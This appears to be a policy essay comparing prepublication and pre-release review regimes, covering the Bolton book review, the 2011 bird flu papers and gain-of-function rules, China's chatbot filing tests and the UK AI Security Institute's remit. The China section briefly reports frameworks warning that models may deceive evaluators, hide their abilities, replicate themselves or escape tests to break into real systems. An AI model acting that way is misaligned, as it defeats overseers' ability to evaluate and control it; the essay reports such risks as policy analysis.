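Knight explained the two results by saying that Ellis had done the wrong kind of review, treating the book like a government document and marking whatever matched a classified record. A prepublication review also has to establish what the government has already made public. Wainstein gives the example of a president's meeting with a foreign leader. The official memorandum of the meeting is classified, including its list of topics. If the press secretary has told reporters the topics, a former official may write about them but not about the details. Under Ellis's method, as Knight understood it, the topics would stay secret too. She also said that he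 had marked passages that were plainly Bolton's own opinions.

White House and Justice Department lawyers pressed Knight to agree that this was just a disagreement between experts. They met with her for 18 hours over five days, trying to persuade her to sign a declaration for the lawsuit. She refused, and the permanent NSC job her superiors had led her to expect was no longer available.

This account comes from an unsworn letter by Knight's lawyer, Wainstein, and Knight had her professional reputation to defend. Wainstein concedes that Ellis "may well have detected certain concerns" that deserved another look. According to the government's complaint, Ellis regularly saw more of the extremely sensitive intelligence than Knight did, so he could have recognized secrets she had no way of knowing about. Four intelligence officials appointed by the president also declared that passages were classified.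 Knight's side objected that they had read those passages in isolation, without knowing how her team had analyzed them.

The evidence of a political motive is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Ellis marked any particular passage because it criticized Trump. During Trump's impeachment trial, which concerned Ukraine, Bolton's lawyer asked for a quick review of the Ukraine chapter, and Ellis told Knight to hold back her reply. The NSC's lawyers also told Knight to phone them about the book instead of emailing. According to Wainstein, when Knight suggested to the government's lawyers that the suit was happening because "the most powerful man in the world" had demanded it, several of them agreed. The government filed its evidence on the passages under seal, so outsiders couldn't check it.

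### The court's rulings

The government sued Bolton on June 16, 2020, a week before the book's release date. It wanted a court order stopping publication, and wanted Bolton to tell his publisher to retrieve and destroy copies already distributed. It also claimed his profits.

Four days later, in *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the order because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies. "With hundreds of thousands of copies around the globe", he wrote, "the damage is done." He still concluded that Bolton had probably disclosed classified information, after reading the classified declarations and questioning the government in a closed hearing without Bolton's lawyers. He had no statement from Knight, whose letter came three months later.

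Lamberth considered it settled that mandatory review of this kind is not an unconstitutional prior restraint. The main authority is *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings of a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book revealed secrets, only that he had skipped the review.

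Under *Freedman*, a film censor has to go to court quickly and prove its case. The rule for former officials is almost the reverse, since one who disagrees with a reviewer has to sue the government and can't publish the book in the meantime. Lamberth thought Bolton should have sued and waited. He dismissed the complaint that four months was too long, because many Americans couldn't renew a passport in that time.

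In a second opinion, *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2021), Lamberth considered the government's claim to the profits. Bolton wanted to gather evidence that the White House had delayed the review and tried to influence classification decisions in bad faith, and more evidence on whether the information was properly classified. Lamberth allowed the first request and refused the second, because he thought only evidence of bad faith could change the outcome. A court may refuse certain remedies, including the one the government wanted, to a party that has behaved badly in the matter. That rule made the White House's motives relevant, whereas the executive order's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment had not been enough to get them examined.

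The examination never took place. The Justice Department, by then under President Biden, dropped the suit in June 2021, and no court decided whether the White House had acted in bad faith.

Bolton's later criminal conviction doesn't settle the matter either, because a person can mishandle secret notes and still publish a book from which a careful reviewer has removed the secrets. *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty* (Diaz, 2026) reports that he admitted one count of retaining national defense information while in office. In December 2026 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted five years (CBS News, *John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison and supervised release*). CBS News links the material he kept to a book, while the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026) describes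 the offense as sending classified information to relatives. Knight had warned the NSC's lawyers early in the review that Bolton was probably working from notes he should have returned.

### Edgar v. Haines

The kind of review Bolton faced also applies to many people without his fame or a large publisher. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former intelligence and military employees challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department and two other intelligence bodies. They complained of vague standards and a lack of firm deadlines. They also alleged that reviewers' decisions sometimes depended on an author's views, and that favored former officials got faster and friendlier treatment.

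A district court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021. Relying on *Snepp*, the appeals court found that the restrictions were a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Because the five plaintiffs had challenged the systems as a whole, the ruling doesn't prevent an author from suing over a particular deletion. But it leaves the agencies free to keep the discretion and slow pace that the plaintiffs objected to, and no court has held a trial on the alleged favoritism.

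### What narrow criteria did and didn't do

The order's criteria did restrain the White House to some extent. The government had to argue that specific passages contained classified information, and to show them to a judge. No official claimed a right to remove a passage because it was unfair to the president, in the way that Maryland's film board might have cut a movie for making contempt for the law look respectable.

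But two officials applied the same criteria to the same text and disagreed about hundreds of passages, so the outcome depended heavily on who made the final decision. By custom, Knight's office did, and Wainstein reports that it had done so in every other review she knew of. The NSC had no regulation of its own for these reviews and borrowed principles from other departments. A Justice Department regulation, for example, requires review "without regard to whether the material is critical of or favorable to the Department". Neither Wainstein's letter nor Lamberth's opinions mention a binding rule that prevented O'Brien from giving the decision to a political appointee.

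A second review can be proper, and someone with access to more intelligence may well catch a real mistake. This one was hard to trust because Ellis and his superiors concealed it from Knight and never discussed the passages with her. Wainstein suggests that a call or meeting could have resolved any genuine concerns within hours. The case is decent evidence that a narrow criterion needs rules about who applies it, but it only weakly supports the claim that the White House censored Bolton for his opinions.

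A capability evaluation would leave less room for this kind of dispute, because two evaluators who run the same model on the same cyber range should get roughly the same score. When they measure uplift, they could still disagree, as Knight and Ellis did, about how much information is already public.

### Private models fall outside the order

Classification rules don't determine who may stop the release of an AI model. The classification order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and a model that a company trains with its own money and staff fits none of these categories. Lending the model to officials for testing shouldn't change this, because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated the model. Officials also have no general right to see the model.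 The June 2026 order on AI encourages developers to give the government 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials could, however, classify a model built under a government contract as work done for the government.

The government can, however, classify its own tests and results. It has classified the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409, so a developer without access to the threshold can't argue that its model falls below it. If officials share classified findings with a developer's cleared employees, those employees take on obligations like Bolton's. They might need permission to publish research on their own company's model, although colleagues who had never seen the findings would not. Reviewers would have to separate what the employees learned from the government from what the company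 already knew, which is the kind of painstaking work that Knight said Ellis had skipped.

The government would probably need a new law to make private AI research secret. Mark and Scher argue that no agency has this authority now, and that courts expect Congress to be clear when it delegates a question of such economic and political importance. They mention a 1917 statute that allowed the patent office to keep some private inventions secret, but a developer can release a model without applying for a patent. They see the Atomic Energy Act as the closest precedent.

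A born-secret rule would fit AI research better than it would fit finished models. A physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns a bomb, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A company could therefore create a restricted model by accident and learn this only from an evaluator, perhaps one applying a secret threshold.

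## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the rules for dangerous biology research

Biology has no born-secret rule, so a virologist who works out how to make a virus spread more easily may normally publish the method. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent before 2011 for withholding a submitted paper on publicly funded research because other people might misuse it. That year, two teams wrote papers describing how they had made bird flu spread through the air between mammals.

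The US government responded with rules that limited review to listed organisms and kinds of experiment. It dropped the list of organisms in 2026, so the case shows what such lists prevent and what can happen without them.

### Two papers and an advisory board

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread between people, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the fear that it would mutate and start doing so. Two teams with US government funding were studying whether it could.

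In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated H5N1 into a form that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had combined the H5N1 gene for the protein that attaches the virus to cells with genes from an H1N1 flu virus. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that this hybrid also spread between ferrets but killed none of them.

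Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Both papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. Accounts differ on whether the journals or government officials asked for the review. The board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes.

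In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously advised the journals to publish both papers without the details that someone would need to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the security risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that approved researchers would still get the full details.

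Fouchier objected that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for to stamp out an outbreak early. He also thought that terrorists had much easier options than engineering a flu virus, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted more than eight months.

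Fouchier and Kawaoka both revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets and said more about the benefits for public health, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The board met again on March 29 and 30. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision.

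The viruses had not changed since December, but the board had more data and a fuller description of them. Kawaoka said that conveying the implications for public health had played a key role. How well the scientists argued for the value of their work therefore influenced the board, as it will influence any body that weighs benefits against risks. That is a good reason not to give such a body a veto. Still, the dispute was over a method for making a virus, and there is no sign that members cared about either scientist's opinions.

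The board advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department made the decision, according to an NSABB press statement (2012). The government accepted the advice, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

The NSABB could only make recommendations, so neither author had to sue, and the board could change its mind without a court case. But its advice had practical force. Two leading journals held back papers for months, and both laboratories depended on money from the government that the board advised. The Rhode Island book commission in *Bantam Books* had no formal power either. The NSABB looks better mainly because it never threatened anyone, made its reasons and votes public, and reconsidered when the authors brought new evidence.

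### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government claimed legal authority over Fouchier's paper. EU export rules cover highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them, and officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export that needed a license. Fouchier considered the work basic research, which the rules exempt. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012.

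A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the manuscript needed an export license. Two years later an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether a license had been necessary. The government had in effect required permission to publish a scientific paper, and no final ruling established that it could. A Dutch export official could have refused permission to publish the manuscript, while the American board could only give advice about it.

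### Fifteen agents and seven effects

While the board was meeting in March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning legitimate research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. The board said the new policy had informed its advice, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012).

The policy applied only to research that the government funded or conducted. Within that, it covered projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the anthrax bacterium. The project also had to be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to drugs or changing which hosts it infects. If a project met both conditions, reviewers judged whether its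 results could be directly misused, and if so they drew up a plan to reduce the risk. A 2014 policy gave universities much of the responsibility for this review.

A reviewer therefore had to ask which organism the scientists were using and what it would be able to do after the experiment. A scientist's views on vaccine mandates or the origin of a pandemic did not affect either answer. The last step, deciding whether someone could misuse the results, required judgment, but a reviewer could reach it only if the project was on both lists. Maryland's film censors could object to any movie they thought might corrupt morals, without a similar preliminary test.

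Outsiders could also check whether a project met the criteria on the lists. Fouchier's project clearly qualified because it changed how a listed virus spread. Kawaoka's was less clear, because a reviewer could have argued about whether a hybrid with mostly H1N1 genes was still the listed virus. But an outsider who knew the facts could have followed that argument and said who was right.

The lists' main weakness was their omissions. The 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed more than 700 people less than a decade earlier. In 2014 the government had to cover coronaviruses separately, by pausing funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. Its 2017 guidance defined the problem by function, covering the enhancement of pathogens likely to spread widely among people and cause severe disease.

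### How the list of agents disappeared

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that combined the two methods, pairing a much longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes. It also added a category defined by pandemic potential. The policy covered more studies than the old rules but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways". Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

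The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and involves at least one of seven listed outcomes. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts immediately called the wording vague and overly broad, though Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline for the replacement passed that September with nothing published.

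The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. The outcomes are nearly the same as in 2012. The big change is that they now apply to any biological agent, which the policy calls "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

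The new definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing, or damage food, water or equipment. Laboratories commonly change the host range of such organisms. In 2012 the list of agents kept most of this work out of the review. Now the phrase about consequences has to keep it out, and it's a poor substitute for the list. The policy defines the phrase as a substantially negative effect on areas such as public health, the economy or the environment, and its examples extend to combined losses in tourism, hunting and fishing.

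The effect "could include an information hazard", which the policy doesn't define. Scientists must also consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." An "epistemic" risk presumably concerns what people know or believe, so a hostile official could try to stretch it to cover a finding that might reduce public trust. To ban the research, the official would still have to show at least a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes. So the policy can't apply to an essay or an opinion poll, but it could give an official a pretext for stopping laboratory work with unwelcome conclusions.

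ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services, defends the change in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calling the old policies "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". The old system did consist of several overlapping documents. But Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 rules for their clarity, thinks the new policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thinks it is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Although the two experts have different instincts about regulation, both preferred the version with a list.

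By late 2026 the policy was in force but mostly not implemented. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. In mid-November, just before the earlier deadline, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, *Immediate*, still told researchers to watch for NIH's guidance. Projects that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused.

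### More power behind the advice

The 2026 policy creates a new body to review research that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Like the NSABB, it only makes recommendations, and the funding agency then decides. The policy calls the body "independent" and "third-party", although federal agencies set it up and its members include officials. The body should finish its review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", a less strict deadline than *Freedman* requires for film censors.

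The penalties are much harsher than any the bird flu researchers faced from Washington. A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited research can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy has no appeal procedure, and the White House gives final approval to every agency's plan for carrying it out. A cautious university will probably steer its scientists away from any work close to the definition, even if the review body would have approved it.

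The policy can also affect publication. To get funding, a scientist has to accept a plan to reduce the project's risks, which may include telling journals about the project before submitting a manuscript and other "information sharing management". The preparedness office says it does not intend to impede publishing. But the government can now influence a paper years before anyone writes it, whereas the NSABB saw the bird flu papers only once they were finished.

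The policy's power comes entirely from funding, so a laboratory that takes no federal money can mostly ignore it. Such laboratories are still "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funds later. This is one way Cato expects voluntary AI standards to become mandatory. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once a federally funded laboratory plans to make the organism.

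### Lists or functions

The best argument for defining danger by function is that an organism's name doesn't determine what it can do. The 2012 list would not have covered work on the coronavirus family that later caused a pandemic. No list of known agents could include a *mirror organism*, a hypothetical microbe built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might threaten most living things. The 2026 policy covers mirror organisms explicitly. A list also gives people a reason to work with a close relative of a listed virus instead of the virus itself.

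The reply is that a function has to be predicted, whereas a scientist can look up whether a virus is on a list. The scientist can only estimate whether an untried experiment will make a virus spread better, and can hardly guess whether an official will consider the consequences "significant". The projects paused in 2025 suggest how this goes wrong. NIH suspended 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd main target for a policy against creating pandemics. Some of the other paused projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

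I don't know of evidence that officials chose any of these projects because of a scientist's opinions.

The complaint is that the pauses were too broad. But the origin of COVID-19 is the subject of a bitter political dispute, and some of the virologists in that dispute also do research that the policy covers. An official who wanted to punish one of them could do so much more easily with the 2026 wording than with the 2012 lists.

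A middle course is to define the function precisely. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* calls for a more exact definition of which experiments raise safety concerns. The 2024 policy moved partway toward such a definition and also kept its list of agents.

AI evaluators can often measure a function that a biologist has to predict, as AISI does with The Last Ones. A criterion based on function can therefore be as easy to check as a list, if it names the task and the score. Uplift in biology is harder to measure, because evaluators have to infer how much a model would help millions of users from tests on a few dozen or a few hundred people. A rule against models that "could" contribute to serious harm would leave an official about as much discretion as the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" does.

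A fixed list of tests would go out of date even faster than the list of 15 agents did. Evaluators need to be able to add a new hacking task without waiting for a new law, but they don't need the same freedom to add a new kind of harm. The 2012 policy made a similar distinction by listing agents and effects separately, so the government could have added coronaviruses to the list of agents without changing the list of effects.

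## China's pre-release tests, where safety and political content are graded together

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to test it for 31 kinds of "safety risk". It sends the results in a single report to the regulator that also censors the Chinese internet. The first risk on the list is inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others include gender discrimination, medical information that contradicts common scientific knowledge, and disclosure of trade secrets.

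Loesel's warning about an American checkpoint relies on this system. But the Chinese test barely covers hacking and biological weapons, the main subjects of American and British government evaluations.

### How a chatbot gets permission

The legal basis for the tests is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies issued jointly in 2023. The Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without following them. They require providers to uphold the "core socialist values" (the Communist Party's official creed), prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect other people's rights, and make their services transparent and accurate.

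The provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement depends on the service's influence on the public, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A developer would have to file for a harmless chatbot with millions of users, but not for a model kept in-house that was capable of hacking a power station.

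The Measures call this a filing, but in practice it works like a license, according to *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report from a Washington think tank that sees Chinese AI as a threat. The report describes a central registry of public AI products and an assessment that each developer has to pass before deployment. Officials can also order a provider to make corrections and can suspend its service. The Measures themselves set no deadline for a decision and give a rejected company no appeal. They leave the filing procedure to an earlier regulation on algorithms.

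The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it. The method comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told providers to submit the results when they file. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance have to sign the report. A national standard based on the 2024 document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and kept nearly all of the earlier document's numbers. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

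### What the test measures

The company first writes at least 2,000 questions that might lead the model to produce risky content. The five groups of risks match the five duties in the Measures.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading "false and harmful information" | 50 |
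| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Rights of others | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Accuracy and reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the rest. It has to update the bank at least once a month.

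Next, the company asks the model at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions and has people check the answers. It also checks at least 1,000 answers with software, such as keyword lists or classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

This is mostly a content evaluation, and its result is hard to interpret because one pass rate covers all the groups. If a provider writes only the minimum of 400 questions about core socialist values in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. The model could give unacceptable answers to half of those and still pass, if it made no other mistakes. Alternatively, it could fail every question about trade secrets and still pass. In practice, this gives the provider little political freedom, because the Measures require it to stop and remove any illegal content it discovers, retrain the model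 and report the matter.

A separate, stricter test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering every risk in the first two groups, and at least 500 that it should answer. It then samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The 2025 standard puts these two rates in an appendix of reference methods and the 90% pass rate in the main text.

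The cap on needless refusals, like the questions in BioTIER that a model should answer, prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. But the Chinese question set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects like health and age. A general chatbot therefore can't avoid the content rules by declining to discuss politics, because it has to answer and the rules apply to what it says.

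If a specialized model doesn't deal with one of these subjects, its developer may leave the subject out of the questions the model should answer, but must then include it in the questions the model should refuse. A tax assistant might therefore have to refuse a question about Chinese history that a general chatbot has to answer, so the question can't be dangerous in itself.

The same criteria also apply to training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a data source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not train on that source. The company must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them clean. Its list of forbidden keywords must have at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each risk to core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company must update the list weekly.

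It is uncertain how strictly the CAC enforces all this. The Georgetown University center that translated the 2025 standard notes that fierce competition and rapid releases may make the more demanding parts hard to enforce.

### Where weapons and loss of control come in

The 2024 document mentioned dangerous capabilities. It warned providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about the risk that someone would use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no questions or pass rate to this warning, and the 2025 standard omits the warning.

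An evaluator could probably still fail a model for giving out a weapon recipe, for example because the recipe endangers national security or other people's health. But the standard doesn't require evaluators to ask for one, and has no method for testing whether it would work. A model could also pass even if it were very good at breaking into networks.

These risks appear instead in the AI safety governance frameworks that TC260 has published every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second added that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its proposed remedies included keeping sensitive weapons data out of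 training and building in circuit breakers for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that models may deceive their evaluators or hide their real abilities, and that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may attack a computer system to complete a legitimate job. It cites recent reports of models that escaped from tests and broke into real systems. The same chapter also warns about models that produce illegal information, so it again groups political risks with technical ones.

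None of the three frameworks is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators can judge companies against the third, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, found no new legal requirements in it. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

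Chinese institutions test for frontier risks, but mostly outside the filing system. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published its own evaluations in 2025, together with a plan for reducing the risks. Concordia AI monitors frontier models independently. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, grew out of an effort to create a body to join international discussions of frontier risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

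The closest thing to a combined test is a benchmark from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. The benchmark already covered content safety, and in February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The spring 2026 issue of AI Safety in China points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT publishes its results without naming the models. The benchmark is separate from the CAC's filing, so content safety and these other risks can be tested together without being part of the same approval.

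Another center under the same ministry began work on a benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, "value alignment" and four other dimensions, with 31 risks in five categories. Those numbers match the filing standard, which the center helped draft, so the benchmark will probably cover the same risks with better tests.

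The separation may not last. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group to write China's AI safety standards and chose the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who oversees some of the country's most serious frontier evaluations, to lead it. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agents and safety guardrails but don't mention weapons. If TC260 adds a biology test to the filing standard, the CAC will be judging weapons risk and political content in the same review.

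### The government's case

The stated purpose of the Measures is to promote the healthy development of AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. They promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and the 2026 framework calls innovation the first priority. The exemption for internal research is consistent with these aims.

The argument for reviewing political content is that a chatbot is a kind of publisher. China already holds online publishers responsible for what they publish, and the Measures treat a chatbot's provider as the producer of its answers, so a company can't excuse an illegal answer by saying a machine wrote it. If officials believe that separatism or a loss of public order could do as much damage as a cyberattack, they have reason to check for both before millions of people use a product.

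Remler rejects this and calls the whole framework "an instrument of political control". That is a fair description of the first group of risks, but the standard also requires consent for the use of personal data in training, lets parents limit how long children use a service, and says users should need no more than four clicks to keep their conversations out of training. Most of the risks in the other four groups would be familiar to a European regulator. Chinese leaders also seem to worry about losing control of AI for its own sake. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports.

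The government's argument fails because the government itself defines the harm. "Harming the national image" can cover an accurate account of an official's crimes, and the government embarrassed by that account decides whether it counts. The first group ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so officials can extend the test by issuing a new regulation, without changing the standard. Precise numbers such as the 95% refusal rate don't narrow the test, because they don't limit which questions it covers.

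### What the merger depends on

China's pre-release test was content review from the beginning. Remler traces the duty to reflect socialist values to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which came before the country had any public framework on loss of control. Weapons appeared later, in non-binding documents. Loesel predicts nearly the reverse for the United States, with politics gradually added to a test for dangerous capabilities, so China is poor evidence for that prediction and better evidence of what happens when one office can define safety as it likes.

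Grading safety and political content together depends on a definition of "safety" that includes the government's reputation, and on giving the censor, the CAC, the final say over a single filing. If the CAC had to approve a model's biology results separately from its political answers, a company could at least tell which had blocked its launch. With a single approval, officials could cite a real danger to block a model they object to on political grounds. Because the party controls the courts, no independent judge can remove the political risks from the list.

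A democratic government could use most of China's testing procedure, including question banks, pass rates and a cap on needless refusals, to test whether a model gives strangers working exploits. Publishing the test is an advantage, since a Chinese company can run it before filing, whereas an American developer may not be allowed to see the classified threshold for its model. Testing before release also matters less than Loesel suggests, because the CAC can have a service suspended after launch over the same content. China would still have political control of its chatbots if it abolished the filing requirement.

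## The UK AI Security Institute: a mandate that excludes bias and free speech

China's internet regulator counts political content as a safety risk. In February 2025 the British government took the opposite approach, announcing that AISI, its testing body, would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This directly limits an evaluator's criteria, but the limit consists of a few sentences by a minister. AISI has since published a very large experiment on how chatbots change people's political opinions.

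### The remit of 2023

The institute's remit included bias when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, safeguards, and loss of control. Dual-use capabilities included help with cybercrime or with biology and chemistry. Societal impacts included biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Persuasion appeared both as a tool for malicious actors and as a societal impact, so the institute could later drop social harms and still have a reason to study persuasion.

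An evaluation of "trust in institutions" could easily have become content review, because the government is one of those institutions. But the founders gave the institute almost no power to make decisions. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

### What the minister excluded

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included the new limit on the institute's work. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

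On the same day, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said more softly that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The statement describes what the institute's staff had supposedly been doing all along, whereas the letter announces what the institute will do.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its tests of models did mostly focus on security. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, covers tests of cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. But the institute had also looked at social harms. Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it had studied whether AI could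 manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects.

Neither version of the exclusion bans work on bias or free speech. An institute that doesn't "focus" on bias could still run a small study of it without contradicting the minister.

The exclusion also has no basis in legislation. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The campaign group ControlAI says that the government had promised to make the institute a statutory body. Until it does, a minister can end the exclusion by writing another letter. MPs could then demand an explanation, but a company that objected to a test of its model's politics would have no statute to cite. The American classification order binds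 officials more firmly, even though a president can rewrite it at will.

The government has since reorganized Kyle's old department, and the AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, wording broad enough to include bias again.

The reason for the exclusion also matters, because politicians who adopt a limit for convenience will soon drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Meyer links the change to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Days earlier, the UK and the US had refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing lends some support to Meyer's explanation, but Kyle said the new name better reflected work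 on serious security risks.

### Who looks for bias now

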